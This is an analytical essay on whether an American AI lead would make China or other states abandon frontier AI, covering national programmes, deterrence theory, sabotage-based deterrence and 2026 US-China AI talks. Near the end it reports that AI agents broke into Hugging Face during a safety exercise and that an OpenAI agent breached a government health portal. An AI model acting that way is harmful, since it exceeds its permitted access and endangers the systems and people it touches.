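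Scarce chips explain more of what companies do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the search for other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and government policy. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American developers use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximise performance, while Chinese developers accept slightly worse performance in exchange for greater efficiency. A company that can't get enough chips has good reason to present small, cheap models as an advantage, although wide adoption also takes plenty of chips.

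China does not seem to have conceded the frontier. Its government has not calmly accepted a lag of several months, and wanted its own Mythos within months of seeing the American one. Its companies still promise AGI. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees that the company would spend two years on the "Touch High Project", an effort to build AI that can improve itself. He also promised heavy investment in safety. Chinese developers have begun to keep some of their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen 4, which suggests that spreading their technology is not their only aim.

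Whatever a company's ambitions, the Chinese government has published no plan for a national crash programme like the Manhattan Project for AGI that the American commission recommended in 2024, and it doesn't give its developers the money or chips that one would require. Rendall and colleagues may be right that China as a state isn't set on racing to superintelligence. Qian warns against the opposite mistake of treating Chinese policy documents as descriptions of what China can do. The AI Plus target for 2027 may not be met, and using AI widely wouldn't by itself produce a better model.

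### Has anyone in China given up?

Some Chinese companies have given up building frontier models. 01.AI, founded in 2023 by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, stopped training very large models early in 2025 and began building products on DeepSeek's instead. Baichuan, another start-up from the same period, narrowed its work to medicine. The American lead is a poor explanation for these decisions. Training had become too expensive for small companies, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving away models as good as anything these companies could build. The chip controls may have contributed by raising the cost of training.

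China as a whole hasn't given up. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi were all still competing to build large models in late 2026. After testing a Moonshot model from November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the frontier of Chinese AI. Z.ai postponed models rather than cancelling them, reportedly because it lacked chips. A secret government project could have closed without outsiders noticing, as the Soviet pause in atomic research in 1941 shows. But if the American lead were discouraging Chinese developers, the first to leave should have been those competing most directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. Instead, the companies that left were the ones that couldn't keep up with DeepSeek.

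## Have states other than China given up building frontier AI?

No government outside the United States and China is known to have closed a programme to build frontier models because the Americans were too far ahead, but few had such a programme. South Korea and the French company Mistral come closest to competing, and both now aim to match the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. In 2026 South Korea lowered its target while raising its spending, partly in response to Mythos, an American model it can't use.

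### Who is trying to build what

The table covers the states with the money or skills to try building frontier AI. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis index, which changed between August and October, so the French and South Korean scores aren't comparable.

| State | Main programme | Money or compute | Stated aim | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Frontier AI project | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), mostly for 10,000 chips | Come close to the best Chinese models | Motif 3: 47 points in August, tenth in the world |
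| France | Mistral, a private company | About $3.4 billion raised in September 2026; 3,800 chips for its latest model | Match the best open-weight models | Mistral Large 4: 38 points in October, against 58 for the best American model |
| European Union | AI gigafactories (very large data centres) | €20 billion planned, partly private | Let Europeans train the largest models | Mistral Large 4 |
| Japan | Support for a domestic developer | About 1 trillion yen planned over five years | A trillion-parameter model, partly for robots | Smaller models such as PLaMo |
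| India | IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion over five years; some 38,000 subsidised chips | Models for Indian languages and public services | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model |
| United Arab Emirates | State-backed institutes and a data-centre campus | 1 gigawatt planned for OpenAI's use | Publish its own models and host American ones | Falcon and K2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-owned company | American approval for up to 35,000 advanced chips | Sell computing power and Arabic AI | ALLaM |
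| Britain | Sovereign AI Unit and public supercomputers | Up to £500 million for the unit | Support British companies and research | No national general-purpose model |

In August, Motif 3 was the best model from any country other than the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

South Korea and France are trying to get near the frontier, and the European Union is paying for computing power that might help. Japan and India are building national models for narrower purposes. Britain and Saudi Arabia rely mainly on American systems; Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American. The Emirates combine all three approaches. One of their best-known models, K2 Think, started from a model that the Chinese company Alibaba published.

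South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, puts national models at 300 billion to 1 trillion parameters and frontier models at 2 trillion to about 10 trillion. Size is a crude guide to ability, but by his measure Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion parameters, and the model Japan is planning are both large national models.

### Mistral

Mistral kept building models even though its previous flagship, Large 3, was very far behind. It released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The new model came one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the index and further behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, according to Xataka's *Mistral da su mayor salto hasta ahora* ("Mistral makes its biggest leap yet"). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53, and Large 3 scored only 9 on the same version of the index.

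Mistral kept going partly because some customers don't want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral trained the model in its own European data centres and plans to have 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. Mistral also points out that many closed models refuse to do security work. Large 4 is among the top five models in the world on an independent index of cyber ability. American developers' caution about cyber attacks has therefore left Mistral a market where it can sell a model that isn't the best in the world.

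Mistral has limited its risk, however. According to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms" any open-weight models* (2026), it has started offering other developers' models to its customers. If its own models fall behind again, it can stay in business without them. It is also not fully independent, because it trained Large 4 on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

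### South Korea lowers its target and spends more

In June 2025 South Korea began a competition to build a national model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's best (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Five teams started, and the government planned to concentrate its support on two finalists.

Several strong companies soon dropped out. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, an early favourite, for adapting foreign models instead of training its own from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. The ministry also eliminated NC AI. Both companies declined the ministry's offer of a second chance, as did Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist. NC AI said it would concentrate on AI for particular industries. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown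 AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), an industry insider said that many companies saw limited returns for the risk. Turning down the state contest did not necessarily mean that these companies were giving up their own models.

The start-up Motif took the vacant place but was eliminated in August, although its model scored 47 on the index. The three surviving teams, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG, scored 37, 35 and 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and experts and users awarded the rest. The government evidently wanted models that Korean businesses would use as well as models that could compete abroad.

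By then South Korea was planning a second, much larger project, the frontier project, which is due to start in March 2027. Private investors will have to match the government's money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. The first project had been handing out chips about a thousand at a time. *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Assembly passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people. That is close to what the ministry had wanted for the frontier project.

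The vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters in October that it was unrealistic to aim to compete with American companies on equal terms. He thought South Korea could come close to China's best models, and that doing so would still solve a great many problems. 안 (2026) reported the exchange in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* ("Vice-minister Ryu: the national model will continue, and we will also pursue frontier AI").

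This target is lower than the old one. The 2025 project was supposed to get within 5% of the leaders, whereas the best Chinese model scored 28% less than the best American one in late 2026. Ryu's remark is the clearest sign in any of these countries that the American lead has made a government aim lower. But the government hasn't reduced its effort in response, since it now plans to buy ten times as many chips. Unlike the followers in the simplest contest models, South Korea found a lesser prize that it considered worth spending more on.

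Bae denies that the government is scrapping the first project, and its final evaluation is due in February 2027. However, its purpose has changed to supplying industry and the public sector with models close to the leading open-weight ones. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes a Korea University professor who doubts that the first project will be needed, because companies and public bodies would choose a Korean frontier model if there were one. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the explanation that American and Chinese progress had overtaken the plan. He said that both countries were already advancing when the government wrote it, and that South Korea had lacked a strategy.

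The new target may also be too high. In November LG published results in which its latest model, K-EXAONE 2.5, beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by a point or two on three of four tests of AI agents, but lost to GLM-5.3 on three of the four. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* ("LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has caught up with China's DeepSeek"), warns that LG ran the tests itself and that V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's lighter models. Money is another problem. An opposition lawmaker put the project's total capital, including private investment, at about 16 trillion won (roughly $12 billion). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in one quarter of 2026.

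### Programmes that governments or companies cut

Britain briefly cancelled something closer to a national AI programme than South Korea did. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, because its predecessor hadn't set aside the money. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. The cut only delayed the supercomputer, which was meant for general research and was never an attempt to build frontier AI.

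The German start-up Aleph Alpha was once Europe's best-known challenger to OpenAI. In 2024 it turned from building large general models to helping companies and governments use AI, and its founder said that having a European language model wasn't enough of a business. The lead of richer American companies probably did matter in this case, because they had made such models cheap to buy.

### Shut out of the strongest models

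In September 2026, OpenAI limited the full cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos. Allied governments could see that American companies had these tools, but most governments couldn't use them. Britain had better access than most because its AI Security Institute tests the strongest American models, but permission to test a model doesn't cover using it to protect a country's banks and hospitals.

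Bae told parliament on 23 October that the frontier project began in April because of Mythos, and that budget talks followed in May. He admitted that South Korea had no access to the model. 이 (2026) reports these remarks, and Bae's description of frontier AI as a strategic asset that the country must have, in *종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"* ("All-day battle over frontier AI"). Ernest Bevin made a similar argument for a British bomb in 1946.

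The timing is also similar. Britain had begun working towards a bomb before the McMahon Act, and South Korea had its first AI project ten months before Mythos. In both cases, being shut out strengthened an existing programme. It is hard to tell how much South Korea was reacting to exclusion, because Mythos also demonstrated what AI could do. Access might have removed the grievance, but South Korea would still have known how far ahead the Americans were. In September Bae wrote that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI "could become far wider than it is today". In terms of the worked example, having nothing looked worse to him than before, as it would even to a country that could rent Mythos for the time being.

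The parallel with Britain is weaker in other ways. Congress cut Britain off by law, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos from most American companies too, and South Koreans can still buy many other American models. Exclusion from a particular model may also be brief, since Anthropic's forecast is that other developers might match Mythos before South Korea's project produces anything. The project makes more sense as insurance against losing access to later models, and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra suggest that this could happen.

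The most important difference is that the United States supplies the allied programmes. In the 1970s it stopped South Korea's bomb programme, but now it lets Nvidia sell South Korea the chips for its own strategic AI project. Washington could block the sale, and South Korea has no substitute of comparable quality, so the project depends on American permission, unlike the British reactor at Windscale. South Korea also has bargaining power, because its companies make most of the fast memory that Nvidia's chips need.

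American chip rules have affected other countries' plans more than they have affected South Korea's. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 close partners, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, but not India, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia or some members of the European Union, such as Poland. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May and negotiated separately with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which then waited until November for approval to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each. The rules delayed the two states' data centres and gave Washington a say in who could use those centres, but neither state gave up its plans.

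### What would an ally want in return for stopping?

Under a nuclear guarantee, the American bomb can protect an ally without leaving American hands. AI is different, because an ally gets most of the benefits by using the model. It would therefore need a promise of access, and the promise would have to cover several things:

- The strongest models, including their cyber features, at about the same time as the American government gets them.
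- Some protection against being cut off, for instance copies of the models running in the ally's own data centres.
- Warning and help with repairs when an American model finds flaws in the ally's critical software.
- Enough chips to run the models, even during a shortage.

Such an offer would be hard to make credible. A president can promise American bombers, but companies own the models and may withhold them for their own reasons. Copies of the models held abroad would reassure the ally but would be easier for China to steal. The ally might also accept access and keep its own laboratories open, and a government checking for this would have trouble telling a frontier programme from an ordinary software industry.

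Nothing like this exists yet. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger its commitment to collective defence. This gives its members some protection against an enemy's AI, but doesn't entitle them to American models. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote exports of American chips, models and software as a package. That offers allies a supplier but doesn't guarantee them the best products.

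The Emirati company G42 came closest to making a bargain. Under American pressure, it removed Chinese equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to get American technology, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. But G42 went on developing AI. This suits American companies, which profit from allied programmes. For example, more than four-fifths of the money South Korea planned for its frontier project is for Nvidia's chips.

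## Would a much larger American lead make China stop?

A much larger American lead probably would not make China stop by itself. It would make it harder for China to catch up, but it would also give Chinese leaders more reason to fear being overpowered and little reason to trust an American promise to leave them alone. They might then try to damage the American programme, or agree to limits on both countries. Even the people who most want a larger lead mostly expect it to make China negotiate, rather than close its laboratories.

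### The case for yes

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 292 people while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. *Situational Awareness* attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead in AI would become a lead of at least 20 years in weapons. He thinks that would be enough to destroy even a nuclear-armed opponent's forces before they could retaliate.

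Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal because it would have no hope of winning such a war. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He also wants a two-year lead because the leader could spend some of that time making its own systems safe, while a two-month lead would leave no time for this.

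Amodei's version, from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, relies on a coalition of democracies. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his hope that these democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would isolate its adversaries until they were better off agreeing to "give up competing".

Anthropic, the company he runs, claimed less in May 2026. In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China would match an American breakthrough from that year in 2029 or 2030, so it would still be building frontier models. Anthropic expects the lead to deter aggression, give Washington leverage over Beijing and improve the prospects for talks on AI safety. It also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. In the worse scenario, China is only a few months behind,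 and companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

The argument for yes doesn't require China to like the United States or share its values. If China were certain to lose, spending more on AI would gain it nothing, and almost any offer would be better than defeat. The American atomic monopoly can't refute this, because the bombs of 1949 were never expected to make the Soviet Union surrender, and no state has yet faced a lead of the kind Aschenbrenner describes. But for his deal to work, several things would have to be true at once:

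- The United States can get a much longer lead and keep it.
- Chinese leaders can see how far behind they are.
- The lead is decisive, even against a state with nuclear weapons.
- China believes the American promise.
- China has no better option than to accept.

### Getting a longer lead and keeping it

The best Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven to nine months, so a two-year lead would be about three times as long. Anthropic hopes to extend the lead by stopping chip smuggling, keeping Chinese developers out of foreign data centres and suppressing distillation.

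Tighter controls may not give the United States a large enough lead to make China stop. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of the advantage in computing power adds a little over three months to the lead. At that rate, the 11-fold advantage that tighter controls might bring would give a lead of about 11 months, even if Chinese developers gained nothing from distillation. A two-year lead would require roughly a 170-fold advantage. This estimate is based on past progress and may be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

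The United States would also have to keep the same policy for years. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Theft could end the lead even faster. Aschenbrenner warned that if China stole the weights of an AI able to do AI research, it could start its own self-improving programme and might overtake the United States by being less cautious.

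### Would China know that it had lost?

Chinese intelligence could observe the construction and power use of very large data centres, so Katzke and Futerman think the United States couldn't keep a superintelligence project secret. But China could know that the project existed without knowing how well it was going. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could therefore both expect to win a war.

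Chinese leaders also have some reason to expect that they can close the next gap, since DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within four months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A two-year lead might change that belief, but by then China would probably have spent two years trying to catch up.

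It would be harder still to know whether the lead was decisive. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, whereas China had more than 600 warheads by 2024. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find China's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and build an impenetrable missile defence. But according to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures. Even with superintelligence, new weapons would also have to be designed, bought and manufactured.

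Neither side could settle this question without a war. A Chinese leader who believed that a few dozen warheads would survive an American attack would have no need to surrender, and could build more missiles and decoys to improve the odds of survival. Second place in AI would then still be worth something, so China would have reason to continue. But if Aschenbrenner is right and second place is worth almost nothing, China would have a strong reason to stop the American programme before it succeeded.

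### Why would China believe the promise?

Aschenbrenner's deal requires China to accept limits now in return for American restraint later. Chinese leaders could foresee that once they had accepted those limits, the United States would be even stronger and China would have little power to punish it for breaking its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a deal to a fight but fail to make one because the side that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep it.

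A larger American lead leaves China with less to gain by resisting a deal, but also with less power to make the United States keep its promise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a kept promise is worth 60 to China, a broken one is worth nothing, and resisting is worth 30. China accepts the deal if it thinks the United States is more than 50% likely to keep its word. If a larger lead reduces the value of resisting to 10, China accepts at anything above about 17%. But if China's weaker power to enforce the promise also lowers its estimate of that likelihood from 60% to 10%, it accepts the deal under the smaller lead and rejects it under the larger one.

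American advocates of a lead have not made the promise easier to believe. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in a phrase quoted by Katzke and Futerman. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to find that reassuring. Aschenbrenner offers not to interfere in China's affairs, but in the same essay he calls Xi a "dictator-for-life" and says that the free world must prevail. Anthropic expects a lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade as well as AI. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably expect further demands after the deal.

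Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

A sincere president might also be unable to keep the promise. A successor could reverse it, as Trump reversed the nuclear deal with Iran. Katzke and Futerman warn that if superintelligence could defeat every foreign army, the few people who controlled it, whether in a company or in part of the government, would also have decisive power inside the United States. China might make a deal with one group of Americans and later find another group in charge.

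The United States could make its promise more credible by leaving China some way to enforce it. China might keep a nuclear force that could survive an attack, or share control of the most powerful AI system. But then the American lead would no longer be decisive. A lead overwhelming enough to force China into a deal would also leave China with no protection if the United States broke the deal.

Aschenbrenner's precedent is the bargain that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. States without the bomb got help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build one, and American military power backed the arrangement. He calls this the only approach shown to work. It worked on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for protection or supplies. But the Soviet Union and China already had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968,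 and the treaty let them keep those weapons. The precedent suggests how a leader might restrain smaller states, perhaps with its main rival's help, but it gives little reason to think the rival itself would give way.

### Sabotage instead of surrender

Aschenbrenner wants to offer the deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the American programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such attempts are so likely that policy should be based on them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is the executive who took out the "AI war" advertisement.

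Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would wait quietly while a rival built a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore disable the project first. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. A state that expected this wouldn't try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

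Hendrycks and colleagues consider the Commission's proposed Manhattan Project for AGI a good example of what not to do. Satellites could easily find it, and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. Moving the computers underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and still wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees. They want governments to keep the standoff stable by making clear what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

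If that argument is right, the United States would have to hold back more as its lead grew. China might spend less on frontier models, because threatening sabotage would protect it more cheaply than building its own superintelligence. The Soviet Union made a similar choice when it dropped its space laser and planned decoys instead. Americans who saw Chinese spending fall might conclude that their lead had discouraged China, although China would only have switched to a cheaper way of protecting itself.

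The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A nuclear power can retaliate after it has been attacked, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds. It may not know how close the rival is, so it could wait too long or attack a data centre that was only serving ordinary customers. Sabotage might also only delay the project, since a developer can keep copies of its models in several places.

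Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a programme, and bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres over research that looked harmless would be extremely reckless. The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes when it was far stronger than either country, but decided against it both times. However, the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take such a risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself.

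Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by assuming, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments are rational and know it. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might risk a limited attack in the hope that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its project, which they think is almost impossible. Or China might expect to win the race, but it would expect that only if the race was close, and then nobody would have time for safety.

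A much larger American lead would rule out the last of these. It would also make theft a bigger problem. If China could steal American models, the lead would disappear, and if it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack. Building up the lead slowly wouldn't help either, because China would see defeat coming and have longer to act.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in 2024. Players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. The players had nothing real to lose, so the game is weak evidence of how often governments would attack. The explanation from Gruetzemacher and colleagues is more useful. They write that states would probably feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already guaranteed their autonomy after somebody acquired the technology. Such a treaty would be more credible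 if the two sides signed it before the lead became overwhelming.

A supporter of the race can reply that both papers assume China would understand its position in time. China might realise what was happening only when an attack could no longer succeed. It might also fear a humiliating deal less than a war with the United States. These objections are reasonable, and they mean sabotage isn't inevitable. But a plan that depends on China realising too late can't also depend on China seeing the lead clearly and negotiating early. Such a plan would also be very dangerous if China realised a little sooner than expected.

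### Could both countries agree to stop?

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between equals is "fanciful". In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals because each had thousands of weapons left, and neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a state that cheated could win everything.

Katzke and Futerman disagree with him because they think winning is worth less. They call the choice a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back if q is more than one in nine. The other rows in the table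 use invented payoffs for a state that races alone.

| Value of racing alone | State holds back if the chance that its rival will do so exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 (Katzke and Futerman) | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | It always races |

Much of the disagreement is about the number in the first column. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control or the end of American democracy. Someone who expects the United States to win and control its superintelligence would set it much higher. A larger lead makes winning more likely, so it probably makes the American government harder to persuade.

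They also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it waits, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore goes ahead. Waiting would be worthwhile if inspections brought the chance of China building one below 10%, so they would need to be good but not perfect.

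Katzke and Futerman think such inspections are possible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI work. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed less computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic. They say that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would ban, and that without verification each side would continue in secret. Superintelligence projects may also be harder to distinguish from civilian work than Katzke and Futerman hope. Z.ai, for example, sells ordinary models while trying to build AI that can improve itself.

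*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how the gap between two states affects whether they pause. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. In the model, a state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that pauses avoids that risk. Each state's choice depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be.

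The table applies their equations to two hostile states, using their values for a winner-takes-all race in which a small advantage matters a good deal. In the last column, the follower would have only a 12% chance of winning if both states paused.

| Harm of a catastrophe, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win | Level states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
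| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Evenly matched states will each join a pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, but the follower in the last column joins only if it is at least 3.6 times as bad. This follower has more to gain than an evenly matched state from racing while the other side pauses, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. In the third row, however, the lead helps bring about a joint pause. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower, knowing this, fears a catastrophe enough to pause too.

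This gives some support to Anthropic's view that a lead makes cooperation on safety easier, provided that China is very worried about losing control of AI. A larger lead might not make it more worried, since some Chinese engineers already see catastrophe as remote partly because their own models are behind. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but much of their evidence is American, such as a poll in which 61% of respondents said AI threatened humanity. China did sign the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

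Roussel and colleagues' model can't show whether a lead would make China abandon its programme. Racing in the model sacrifices some safety but costs no money, so a follower with a tiny chance of winning still has no reason to save its effort. In the contest models, followers quit to avoid that expense. A state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can also still build superintelligence first, only more slowly and safely, so even when both states pause, they behave more like careful competitors than states that have given up.

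### What brought the two governments to talks in 2026?

The American lead did not produce much cooperation in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, a large American delegation went to Switzerland that year to discuss the dangers of AI, but the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic question and soon changed the subject to export controls. In November, Biden and Xi did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but says its team didn't seem very interested.

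Anthropic's Mythos model changed that. In May 2026, a month after its announcement, American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Trump and Xi then met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

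They met again at the White House in late September and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The spokesman quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* referred instead to an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence, and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI.

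Earlier that month, China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which would have left the chip controls in place. Amodei proposed using part of the lead to work on safety, roughly as Aschenbrenner had recommended. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei, but Trump, who wanted to preserve American leadership, played down the idea.

The talks went ahead on narrower subjects. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he planned to take the dialogue further when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around the time of a regional summit on 18 and 19 November.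 He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

An American lead doesn't fully explain these talks, though Anthropic could cite them in support of its argument. China was discussing AI safety within weeks of an American company demonstrating a clear lead, but the United States had also been ahead in 2024, when the talks went badly. The demonstration also made Washington more willing to talk, which a lead doesn't explain, even if it might explain the change in Beijing.

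The talks aren't much more consistent with Goldstein and Salib's argument that evenly matched powers should prefer cooperation. China was still months behind the United States, and neither government proposed a shared laboratory or a halt. McGuire thinks China's belief that it can catch up makes cooperation harder.

Shared fear best explains the agenda. Bessent wanted to discuss uncontrollable AI agents and the danger that terrorists or criminals might get AI that could carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons. These dangers threaten both countries, whichever has the better models. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Still, the fear is hard to separate from the American lead, because Mythos's capability both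 frightened the two governments and put the Americans ahead.

Nothing the two governments announced by mid-November limited what either could build. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. McGuire suggested that the relationship might not support much more than the September results. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for emergencies in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and both kept building missiles.
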